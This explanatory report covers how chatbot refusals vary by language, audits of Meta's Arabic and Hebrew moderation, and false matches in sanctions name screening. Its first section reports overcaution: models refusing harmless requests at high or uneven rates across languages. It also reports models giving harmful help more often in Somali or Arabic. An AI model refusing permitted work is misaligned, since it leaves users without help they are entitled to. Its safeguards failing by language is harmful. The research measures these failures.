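A difference of 169 to 0 can't be luck, but it has other possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they detected refusals. If they searched for English phrases, they would have found none in the Swahili responses, however often the model refused. Translation could also matter, since native speakers found errors throughout the Swahili prompts, including a wrong word for "Sikh". The researchers argue that the difference doesn't depend on translation quality, but a model can't react to a group's name if the translation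 garbles it. Mistranslation is less likely to explain the result for common terms such as "Black person".

Some of these sentences invite a stereotype, like some of the unfinished questions that Leidinger and Rogers used, so not all 169 refusals were clearly mistakes. On race and ethnicity, 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.2's English completions contained a stereotype, compared with 51.2 per cent in Swahili. Refusals probably account for part of that difference, since the model refused less often in Swahili and a refusal doesn't contain a stereotype.

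### Somali and the problem of unusable answers

Fewer refusals can also mean weaker protection. In May 2026, Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small downloadable models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. A native speaker had checked the translations. All four refused far fewer requests in Somali:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gave harmful help in Somali | Unclear reply in Somali |
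|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In most cases where a refusal was missing, the models replied in the wrong language, repeated fragments or went off topic instead of giving harmful help. Aya gave harmful help less often in Somali than in English, where it did so for 17 per cent of requests. Protection did weaken for Llama and Gemma, which refused every harmful request in English.

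Dahir then tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Aya refused 34 per cent of them, Qwen 12 per cent, Gemma 4 per cent and Llama none. But only 2 per cent of Llama's answers were helpful. Gemma did best with 32 per cent, and Qwen gave no helpful answers. A test that recorded only refusals would have ranked Llama first for Somali users.

Dahir did not ask the harmless questions in English, so the test doesn't measure how much the language affected false refusals. Oddly, Aya refused harmless requests in Somali far more often than harmful ones, so its refusals seem to have depended little on what the user asked.

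### Harmless prompts in Arabic, Persian, Russian and other languages

The best comparison of false refusals comes from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They took harmful requests, removed the words that made them harmful, translated the remaining template and filled the gaps with harmless words in each language. These are some of the refusal rates for the resulting prompts:

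| Language | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 36.3% |
| Arabic | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 36.9% |
| Persian | 5.9% | 6.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 33.0% |
| Russian | 9.5% | 7.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 36.3% |
| Ukrainian | 4.2% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 32.4% |
| Urdu | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 30.7% |
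| Amharic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 17.4% |

An Arabic speaker would get more false refusals than an English speaker from Llama and fewer from Olmo. Both differences are larger than the point or two that could be chance with about 500 prompts per language. The choice of model matters more than the language, since GPT-OSS refused more in every language in the table than the other four models did in any language.

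A link between the language and a conflict doesn't explain the pattern either. Among all 60 languages, Llama's rate was highest for Dutch, at 27.8 per cent. Im and colleagues likewise found much higher false refusal ratios in Spanish when they asked models to remove hateful language, and text length did not explain them.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the prompts still resemble harmful requests. When people who spoke the languages checked a sample, they agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels. Counting harmful and harmless prompts together, they accepted 79 of 80 labels in English and 67 of 80 in Ukrainian. They did not check the other languages in the table. The harmless words differed between languages, so the prompts are not exact translations.

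In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested models on 10,823 harmless prompts that people had written in Arabic, not translated into it. The false refusal rates were 8.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, 9.5 per cent for its 3B version, 10.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B, 19.4 per cent for ALLaM and 28.8 per cent for Fanar. ALLaM and Fanar were built mainly for Arabic, so building a model for a language doesn't guarantee fewer false refusals in it.

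Refusal rates also vary with how Arabic is written. Zbib and colleagues converted prompts from standard Arabic into dialects and into Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and numerals and is common in text messages. Llama refused 49.6 per cent of 520 harmless Arabizi prompts, ALLaM 45.0 per cent and Fanar 3.3 per cent. The model that labelled the replies was less accurate on Arabizi (77.5 per cent) than on the other forms (at least 87.5 per cent), but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Llama and Fanar, which a test using only standard Arabic would miss.

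*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes Persian replies that begin with an explanation and refuse later, or never refuse explicitly. The judge model usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start. One model in the evaluation often refused harmless queries in Persian, so a tester who relied on that judge could easily underestimate the problem. None of these tests included Hebrew.

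### Why refusals differ between languages

A common explanation is that developers do most refusal training in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English words, which would explain why the Swahili versions caused no refusals. If this were the main cause everywhere, models would refuse both harmless and harmful requests less often in other languages.

Olmo 3.1 32B fits that prediction. It refused fewer harmless prompts in Arabic than in English, and it gave harmful answers to 13.9 per cent of harmful prompts in Arabic but only 0.2 per cent in English. Llama 3.3 70B instead refused more harmless prompts in Arabic than in English and gave fewer harmful answers, 3.4 per cent against 8.0 per cent. It refused harmless prompts most often in Dutch, where it gave harmful answers to only 0.4 per cent of harmful prompts. Changing the language seems to make each of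 these models more or less likely to refuse in general, much as changing a classifier's threshold makes it more or less strict.

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which provides stronger evidence than comparing finished models. They gave a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, extra safety training in 44 languages, using examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Its average false refusal rate outside English rose from 2.7 to 28.4 per cent, while the English rate stayed at 10.3 per cent. Harmful answers outside English fell from 21.5 to 4.3 per cent. So Olmo's low false refusal rate in other languages did come partly from a lack of safety training in them.

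The same training had different effects on other models. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, false refusals outside English rose only from 10.3 to 13.4 per cent. A second round, which trained the models to prefer the better of two answers they had generated, reduced the rate to 6.3 per cent for Apertus and 19.8 per cent for Olmo. An operator who adds safety training in Arabic or Ukrainian therefore needs to measure false refusals in those languages again.

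Olmo's false refusals in Irish rose from 4.4 to 27.1 per cent after both rounds, although Irish was not among the 44 languages and has no close relative among them. Refusals therefore depend on more than the words a model saw in training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) offers a possible reason. It finds that the internal pattern linked to refusal is broadly similar across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart in English. A model can thus learn to refuse in another language without learning to judge equally well when to refuse in it.

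Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text, and that the software that splits words into pieces may produce Zulu fragments that resemble forbidden words. But seven of the eight models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested refused fewer harmless prompts in Zulu than in English, whereas general caution should raise false refusals too. Lipphardt and colleagues also link the open refusals in German to stricter content rules. Only three of the eight models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested refused more harmless prompts in German than in English.

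Poor command of Zulu is a simpler explanation for at least some of the evasive answers. Lipphardt and colleagues counted irrelevant replies and requests for clarification as evasive, and the Somali test shows how often models produce such replies when they don't know a language well. A tester can check this by asking a few questions in Zulu about subjects that no filter would block, such as how to boil rice. If those answers are just as vague, the model needs better Zulu, and loosening its safety rules won't help.

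## Auditing social media moderation during a conflict

An auditor of a social media platform has to work with what people posted, whereas someone testing a chatbot can write two requests that differ in a single word. In a war, the two sides post about different things, in different languages and in different amounts. BSR faced this problem when it reviewed Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board had asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated the two languages without bias.

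From September 2021 to April 2022, BSR analysed Meta's internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, including decisions by human reviewers and automated systems, and read the files on individual removals and account restrictions. It also interviewed Meta's staff and a wide range of users and organisations in the region and elsewhere. BSR used the data to check what it heard in interviews, but judged that the data did not meet the standard for detailed publication. Outsiders therefore know the direction of most differences it found, but not their size. BSR also warned readers not to treat its conclusions as an audit, since it relied on information from Meta and others.

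### Errors in both languages

BSR found more over-enforcement of Arabic content than of Hebrew content per user, after adjusting for the number of people who speak each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta's systems also had a much higher rate of proactive detection in Arabic, which means flagging possible violations without waiting for a user to report them. BSR's two main reasons were that Meta's rules reflect US law on terrorist organisations and that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

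BSR named two possible causes of the wrongful Arabic removals and asked Meta to investigate them. The classifiers may have made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Cases also rose to as much as ten times the normal level on the worst days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language to handle them.

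Meta also left up posts that broke its rules. In Arabic, these included incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. BSR's evidence suggested that under-enforcement was greater in Hebrew, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. The lack of a classifier spared Hebrew speakers some wrongful removals but exposed Arabs and others to more abuse. Still, BSR found Israeli accounts that had lost harmless posts or been wrongly restricted.

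BSR could say less about antisemitism. Meta recorded how severe an item of hate speech was but not whom it attacked, so it couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Organisations that monitor antisemitism had collected clear violations that Meta had neither detected nor removed, although BSR could not verify their data. BSR thought Meta's reviewers and policy staff lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise some of this content and didn't know some of the languages people posted it in, including smaller European ones.

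BSR found that when WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, correctly acted against groups run by designated terrorist organisations, it disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics. They had presumably joined the groups to follow events. WhatsApp restored the accounts when it learned of the mistake.

### How a wrongful strike outlasts a removal

When Meta removes a post, it may also put a strike on the user's account. Strikes can stop people from posting for a time, make their accounts harder to find, or push their later posts further down other people's feeds. BSR called false strikes a key problem in May 2021. A journalist who lost one harmless video could reach fewer people with later videos, at a time when people most needed news. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find, but not when it had moved their posts down the feed.

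A successful appeal removed the strike. Without an appeal, the strike stayed, even if Meta later learned that it had made the same mistake with other people's posts. Meta also penalised breaches of its dangerous organisations policy more heavily than hate speech or incitement to violence. Palestinians were more likely to face these heavier penalties, whether or not they had broken the policy, because Hamas governed Gaza and some political candidates had ties to listed groups.

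Many users told BSR that fewer people were seeing their posts, and strikes are only one explanation. Meta had temporarily reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its subject, to lower the risk of violence. Two technical faults also reduced the reach of Instagram stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. An auditor who counts only removed posts will miss these drops in reach, but counting only complaints about reach will mean blaming moderation for some technical faults.

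### Equal error rates, unequal removals

The review's central weakness is that nobody knew how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules, though Meta could estimate this for the Arabic-speaking market as a whole. Without the local number, neither total removals nor even wrongful removals per user can show that Meta treated one language more harshly.

Suppose a platform removes 70 per cent of rule-breaking posts and 1 per cent of harmless posts in each of two languages. All the numbers here are invented:

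| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 10,500 | 700 |
| Harmless posts removed | 2,850 | 990 |
| Total removed | 13,350 | 1,690 |
| Harmless posts removed per 1,000 users | 285 | 99 |

The platform removes nearly eight times as many posts in language A, although its error rates are identical. Most of the difference comes from the larger number of rule-breaking posts in that language. Users of language A also lose nearly three times as many harmless posts each, because they post three times as much. Adjusting for population, as BSR did, would not remove either difference.

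Equal removal totals can be just as misleading. If a platform removes 2,680 of 100,000 posts in each of two languages, 1,980 of those removals might be mistakes in one language and 980 in the other.

BSR acknowledged that it had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so its comparison of rates is weaker than its evidence on causes. Even without that data, it could establish that Meta had a classifier for only one of the two languages and that individual posts were harmless. BSR could therefore identify what it called unintentional bias, meaning that neutral-looking policies and processes affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no sign that Meta or its employees meant to favour either side.

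Dozens of civil society groups, including Human Rights Watch, welcomed the review in a joint statement but rejected the word "unintentional". They said they had warned Meta for years, and argued that a bias becomes intentional when a company knows about it and doesn't correct it. Their argument about responsibility is fair but doesn't contradict BSR's findings about motives, a distinction that makes little difference to a person who lost a post.

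Some unequal treatment comes from the rules themselves, so an auditor can't detect it by counting enforcement errors. In 2021 Meta had no exception for praising a listed organisation's work in government. Somebody in Gaza who thanked a Hamas-run ministry for repairing a water main could break the rules, while an Israeli who thanked an Israeli ministry could not. In its decision on the Syrian speeches, the Oversight Board raised a similar concern that Meta's rules allowed users to call for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, however either side behaved. An auditor should report such differences separately from enforcement errors, because better reviewers would only apply the unequal rules more consistently.

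### Cases that users send in

Campaign groups and academics can't see Meta's internal records, so they usually ask users for examples. In October 2023, at the start of the war in Gaza, Human Rights Watch asked on Instagram, X and TikTok for evidence of online censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It posted the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited people of any viewpoint to email screenshots and details.

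By 28 November, Human Rights Watch had received 1,285 reports. Researchers discarded those with too little evidence, those on other subjects, and posts that might incite violence or hatred. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel. Human Rights Watch said that the cases didn't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People who follow a human rights organisation, trust it and hear about its request differ from other users.

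Human Rights Watch's collection is better evidence of what can go wrong. In more than 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal, so Meta's appeal figures would have missed those cases. Most of the posts were in English, so poor knowledge of Palestinian Arabic can't explain most of the cases. An auditor would have to look at other causes, such as the rules, the names in the posts, or waves of user complaints. Human Rights Watch concluded that the censorship was "systemic and global" and had grown worse since 2021. The posts came from over 60 countries, which shows that it happened in many places, but a collection with no count of correct decisions and no matching collection from 2021 can't show a trend.

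Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, went further by having other people judge the posts. In May 2021 one of the researchers asked about 10,000 Facebook followers, most of them Arabs, to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and the request was shared more than 1,300 times. The team kept 448 posts, and ten Arab annotators assessed each one. About 60 per cent of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71 per cent personally thought Facebook should have left them up.

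The 60 per cent is not an error rate for Arabic moderation, because only people who had lost a post and wanted to report it took part, and 93 per cent of them called Facebook highly biased. Only 4 per cent of the responses came from Palestine, against 44 per cent from Egypt, so the posts provide little evidence about Palestinian dialect. Armed or political groups such as Hamas, or their leaders, were the subject of 41 per cent of the posts. An annotator might consider a post praising a Hamas founder acceptable political speech even though Meta's policy banned it. The researchers gave the annotators an Arabic translation of Facebook's public standards, but acknowledge that Arab users may understand those standards differently from the company.

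Appeals rarely helped these users. Magdy and colleagues report that 16 of them got a restriction lifted, which is roughly 5 per cent of the 300 or so who appealed. The paper's figure of 3.6 per cent is a share of all 448 cases.

Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem of who takes part. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) covers a report on 3,520 cases of suspended accounts, restricted posts and reduced visibility on Facebook and Instagram. That is more than three times as many as Human Rights Watch had, but a count of complaints doesn't give an error rate.

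### Facebook's own error figures

An internal Facebook document from December 2020, before the fighting in 2021, put the error rate of the company's Arabic terrorism filters at 77 per cent, according to the WIRED article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that Facebook had seen no evidence of such poor performance. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, gives the same percentage but attributes the mistakes to human moderators. The two accounts can't both be complete, and the difference matters because retraining a classifier won't correct mistakes made by human moderators.

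The figure most plausibly means that 77 of every 100 flagged posts were harmless. It can't plausibly mean that Facebook flagged 77 per cent of all harmless Arabic posts. WIRED's description of the result as worse than a coin flip is misleading. If one post in 1,000 supports terrorism, a coin would flag half of all posts, and 99.9 per cent of those would be harmless. A filter whose flags are correct 23 per cent of the time can be useful if it passes the flagged posts to a reviewer who knows the dialect. It does far more damage if it removes them itself, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell how often that happened.

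MPR News also reports that Facebook found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. WIRED gives a similar figure for appeals by owners of disabled advertiser accounts, so both outlets may be describing the same statistic. People who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate among everyone who lost a post could be much lower. The success rate was only 5 per cent among the users who wrote to Magdy and colleagues, so these figures depend heavily on whose appeals are counted.

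Meta rechecks removals that may be mistakes through a system called high-impact false positive override. In one case, the Oversight Board found that Meta had removed a post under its terrorism rules although the post mentioned no designated person or organisation. The Board has recommended that Meta expand this rechecking across languages. Rechecking could help people who never appeal, but it covers only the posts that Meta chooses to recheck.

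### Sampling removed and untouched posts

A better audit would draw two random samples for each language or dialect, one of posts the platform removed and one of posts it left up. People who speak the dialect would relabel both without knowing which posts the platform had removed. The first sample shows how many removals were mistakes, and the second shows how much rule-breaking content the platform missed.

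Suppose people wrote 200,000 posts in one dialect during a week of fighting, and the platform removed 10,000 of them. Annotators relabel 500 of the removed posts and find that 150, or 30 per cent, were harmless. They also relabel 2,000 of the posts that stayed up and find that 20, or 1 per cent, broke a rule. Scaling both results up gives an estimate for the whole week:

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
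|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 7,000 | 1,900 | 8,900 |
| Harmless posts | 3,000 | 188,100 | 191,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |

The platform wrongly removed 3,000 of 191,100 harmless posts, or about 1.6 per cent, and missed 1,900 of 8,900 rule-breaking posts, or about 21 per cent. An auditor can compare these two rates between Arabic and Hebrew even if one language contains far more incitement than the other, but BSR did not have either rate.

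The estimate of missed posts is the less certain of the two because it rests on only 20 posts. Its 95 per cent interval is about 1,100 to 2,700. Auditors can narrow the interval by taking more of the sample from posts that a classifier scores as risky, then weighting the results back to the true proportions. If half of the missed posts are among the riskiest 3 per cent, taking 300 of the 2,000 sampled posts from that group would narrow the interval by only about a fifth. Taking half the sample from each group would give no improvement, because the other half of the missed posts are scattered among the remaining 97 per cent.

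That assumption comes from the closest thing to a published model for such an audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues started with a copy of all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, each saved ten minutes after it appeared. They drew representative samples in eight languages, 540,000 tweets in total, and had three trained native speakers label each tweet. Five months later, about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online.

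Saving posts early lets outside auditors read what a platform later deletes, but it misses any post that a filter removes within ten minutes. A missing tweet may also have been deleted by its author. Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets, so they treated account suspensions as clearer evidence of action by Twitter. Their method is therefore much better at finding under-enforcement than wrongful removals. To find both, an auditor needs the platform's own log of what it removed, when and why.

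In their simulation, classifiers ranked tweets and people reviewed the worst ones. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many because of the volume of tweets and because the classifiers performed worse. A platform that gives both languages the same number of reviewers would therefore protect Arabic users less than German users.

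Relabelling conflict posts is slow. In a study of the war in Tigray, seven experts who between them knew Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English spent four months labelling 340 posts from X, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content*. A sample of 2,500 posts per dialect would need either many more people or simpler questions. For a comparison between Arabic and Hebrew, some annotators should label posts in both languages. Otherwise, a difference between two groups of annotators could look like a difference in moderation.

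The auditor should also record whether a classifier, a user or a government flagged each post, and whether the removal added a strike to the poster's account. Busy days should be sampled separately, because reviewers facing ten times the usual number of cases may make different mistakes.

### What Meta did by 2023 and 2024

In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (2022), Sissons, Meta's human rights director, set out the company's first response to BSR's 21 recommendations. She said Meta would carry out ten in full and four in part, and would study six more. It declined the remaining one, which was to pay for public research on how terrorism law should apply to platforms. By then Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech.

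In its 2023 update, Meta counted five recommendations as complete and ten as in progress. It had analysed two years of data and concluded that sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. It was also adding software to recognise dialects. Dialect routing was still unfinished in September 2024, three years after BSR started work, although Meta said it had routed Arabic posts more appropriately after October 2023. It had also increased its capacity to moderate Hebrew.

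From February 2023, Meta blocked Facebook users from posting after seven strikes instead of two. This probably helped people with one or two wrongful strikes, but it may have helped less when Meta removed posts under its terrorism rules, because those removals could bring a heavier type of strike. In 2024 Meta replaced its broad ban on "praise" of listed organisations with a narrower one on "glorification". It also stopped giving strikes for some unclear references to terrorist attacks and banned ideologies, but still removed the posts.

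BSR recommended that Meta assess the accuracy of its terrorism rules in Arabic and measure over-enforcement and under-enforcement during crises, which would have produced the missing evidence. Meta replied that it already did both, but its updates gave no error rates. Meta also still had no count of hate speech by target, so BSR's question about antisemitism remained unanswered. Nor had it published the number of posts it removed after government requests.

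Twelve civil society groups criticised this lack of data in an October 2024 letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024). They said that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while leaving up incitement in Hebrew, and they doubted that the Hebrew classifier worked well enough. They asked for the classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that break a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags). Those are the right figures to request, but they should cover the Arabic classifiers too, so that the two languages can be compared.

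### The Iran war, Sudan and Myanmar

Government requests became an issue again during the 2026 war with Iran. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) describes company records of Israeli requests to remove posts that mourned Ayatollah Khamenei, supported Iranian attacks or showed missile impacts. Meta complied with some of them. It told Biddle that it judges every reported post by its own rules, whoever reports it, but didn't say how many requests it had granted.

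Meta's answer doesn't show whether the outcome was fair. Suppose two sides each publish 1,000 rule-breaking posts, and a government reports 600 of its opponents' posts while only 100 of its supporters' posts are reported. Reviewers who judge every reported post correctly will still remove six times as many posts from the government's opponents. The groups that answered BSR in 2022 claimed that Meta had granted about 90 per cent of requests from Israel's Cyber Unit. That rate might mean that Meta deferred to the government, or that the government mostly reported clear violations. Relabelling a random sample of the requests would help show which.

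Other users made the opposite complaint, accusing Meta of failing to identify influence campaigns sponsored by the Iranian state, according to *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* (Combs, 2026). Both complaints could be correct, as in 2021, when Meta removed both too much and too little content in the same language.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* documents two Instagram posts that Meta wrongly removed. After the Iranian government's violent crackdown on protesters in January 2026, two users posted videos of the dead with Farsi captions that warned viewers and condemned the killings or described their scale. Meta's rules allow such footage when people share it to raise awareness, but Meta restored the posts only after the Board intervened. Meta had removed them under its rule on graphic violence, so these cases don't show that it reacted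 to the word "Iran".

In Sudan, the available evidence mostly concerns content that platforms left up. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to keep a video in which fighters from the Rapid Support Forces, a group on Meta's list, detained a man in a military vehicle. In Myanmar, the group Human Rights Myanmar reported clear examples of hate speech to Facebook and found that over a third were still online a month later, according to DVB's *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026). This is a useful test of how Facebook handles reports, but it doesn't cover harmless posts, because the group didn't report any.

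Build Up's *Sudans Digital Battleground* (2026) draws on far more material: 3.97 million posts from X, 147,000 from Facebook and 42,300 TikTok videos, published between February 2024 and February 2025. The researchers used keywords to find posts about the two warring armies and to identify hate speech, but keywords can't reliably distinguish a threat from a report of one. The data also contain only posts that were online when the researchers collected them, so a harmless post that a filter had already deleted for naming the Rapid Support Forces would not appear.

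## Why sanctions screening flags the wrong people

A bank has to know whether a person is under sanctions before it makes a payment, because the law forbids it to deal with listed people, whereas a chatbot can usually answer a question that names someone without knowing this. Banks therefore compare the names of customers and payees with those on sanctions lists, and nearly all the alerts they have to check concern someone other than the listed person. Which innocent people get flagged depends on whom governments have listed, how officials have spelled the names in Latin letters, and how many other people have similar names.

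### From a name to an alert

For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) built a small screening system that follows the usual steps. It puts a customer's name in lower case and removes accents and punctuation, then compares the result with every Latin-script name and alias on the UK and EU lists. Each pair gets a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 85 or more raises an alert. The scoring method ignores word order and extra words, so "Ali Hassan" scores 100 against a listed "Hassan Ali Mahmoud". Without that tolerance, listed people could avoid detection by leaving out a middle name.

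Names have often been transliterated, or converted from one script to another, before the program runs. About 72 per cent of the list entries that Huyut used also give the name in a non-Latin script. One official chose a Latin spelling for the list, and another may have chosen a different one for a passport. OpenSanctions, which publishes an open database of listed people and companies, notes in *More than a Technical Problem* that Arabic leaves many vowels unwritten, so the same name can become Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed. Transliteration can also make different names look alike, because Latin spellings of Chinese names lose information in the characters.

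An analyst then compares the customer with the list entry. Under the written policy in Huyut's test, the analyst may clear the alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry, or if the name is clearly a different one. A different spelling or nationality isn't enough. Unresolved alerts go to a second investigator. For a payment, the analyst may have only a name and perhaps a country to compare.

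Each firm chooses its own threshold. OFAC offers a free search tool but does not recommend a score because the circumstances of each search differ, according to its *Sanctions List Search Tool*. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms that want fewer false positives.

Some banks also score the date and place of birth. Kim and Yang, in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, describe a common Dutch scheme that gives up to 70 points for the name and 15 each for date and place of birth. A bank that raises alerts at 75 points will miss a listed payee whose payment order gives only a name, since even a perfect name match scores 70. At 60 points it will catch that payee, but it will also flag every customer whose name is at least 86 per cent similar to a listed name, even if the birth date rules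 them out.

### Scoring two spellings of a name

The best-known way to compare spellings is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. "Mohammed" becomes "Muhammad" with two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the length of the longer name gives a similarity:

1 − 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75

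Jaro–Winkler similarity counts shared letters instead, and gives extra credit for a shared beginning. It starts with the Jaro similarity:

Jaro = [m ÷ (length of first name) + m ÷ (length of second name) + (m − t) ÷ m] ÷ 3

Here m is the number of letters that the names share in roughly the same positions, and t is half the number of those letters that appear in a different order. Mohammed and Muhammad share six letters (M, H, A, M, M and D) in the same order, so m is 6 and t is 0:

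(6 ÷ 8 + 6 ÷ 8 + 6 ÷ 6) ÷ 3 = 0.83

The second step adds a bonus for identical letters at the start, up to a maximum of four:

Jaro–Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × (identical first letters) × (1 − Jaro)

Only the first letter is the same here, so the score rises to 0.85. The table compares this pair with two others.

| Pair | Same name? | Edit similarity | Jaro–Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed, Muhammad | Yes | 0.75 | 0.85 |
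| Aleksandr, Alexander | Yes | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Hamid, Hamad | No | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Hamid and Hamad are different Arabic names, but they score higher on both measures than the two pairs of alternative spellings. A bank that sets its threshold low enough to match Muhammad with Mohammed will therefore also confuse Hamid with Hamad.

Comparing sounds doesn't distinguish Hamid from Hamad. OFAC's tool combines Jaro–Winkler with Soundex, which reduces a name to its first letter and a code for the consonants that follow, so both names become H530. The tool scores the whole name and its separate parts, then reports the higher score. It has used another algorithm as well since January 2021, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021).

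The same spelling problems make the program miss listed people. Huyut created synthetic customers who were listed people with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The program found every customer whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5 per cent of those with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names, and 69 per cent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also produce more false matches. A bank may therefore wrongly flag many customers with Arabic names and still miss a larger share of the listed people among them than among other customers.

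### The arithmetic of rare targets

In an invented example, a bank has a million customers, 10 of whom are on a sanctions list, and its software flags 9 of those 10. One customer in ten has a name that is common on the list. The software flags 3 per cent of these customers and 0.2 per cent of everyone else.

| | Customers | Share flagged | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names common on the list | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
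| Other names | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.48% | 4,800 |

The bank gets 4,809 alerts, and 9 of them, about one in 530, are correct. The first group makes up a tenth of the customers but accounts for 62.5 per cent of the false matches. A customer in that group is 15 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one outside it.

Most of the alerts are wrong because listed people are rare, and the same can happen with a filter for terrorist posts. Even if better software cut the false matches to 480 and still caught the same 9 people, 98 per cent of the alerts would be false. That percentage doesn't show which customers are wrongly flagged.

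Vendors often say that at least 90 per cent of alerts are false, and Kim and Yang say over 90 per cent but give no data. These figures are unverified, and they are probably too low for a bank like the one above. For the share to be as low as 90 per cent, the software would have to wrongly flag only 81 of the bank's million customers.

The best official figure comes from the European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022), which says that up to 9.4 per cent of cross-border instant euro payments are rejected because of inefficient sanctions screening, and that 99.8 per cent of these rejections are wrong. The payment companies that supplied the data reported alert rates between 0.4 and 9.4 per cent, so the higher figure is the worst case. An instant payment should arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to check an alert, so the company rejects the payment or sends it more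 slowly. EU lawmakers later accepted that the large majority of flagged payments involve no person on a sanctions list, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*.

*The OFAC List* (Sinnar, 2007), a report for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, describes how the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan checked its employees, patients and health care providers and got 6,000 false matches and no true ones.

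### Whose names are on the lists

The Lawyers' Committee counted about 6,420 names, including aliases, on the US Treasury's list in August 2006. The government had listed 2,134 of them as global terrorists and 2,315 under its two drug trafficking programmes. Sinnar reports that most names on the list were, or appeared to be, Muslim, Middle Eastern or Latino.

By 2023, most people on the US, UK, EU, UN, Swiss and Canadian sanctions lists had Slavic names, because governments had sanctioned so many Russians after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Castellum.AI, which sells sanctions data, counted about 18,500 people on these lists for *The Mohammad Bias*. Mohammad was still the most common single name, at 4 per cent in all its spellings. It appeared 255 times on the US list, compared with 104 for Alexander.

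The UN list is different because Russia can veto additions to it. The names Alexander and Vladimir did not appear on it, and 51 per cent of the people listed had Muslim names. Mohammad accounted for 9 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent on Canada's own list. A bank that screens against several lists will flag a different mix of customers from one that uses only the UN list.

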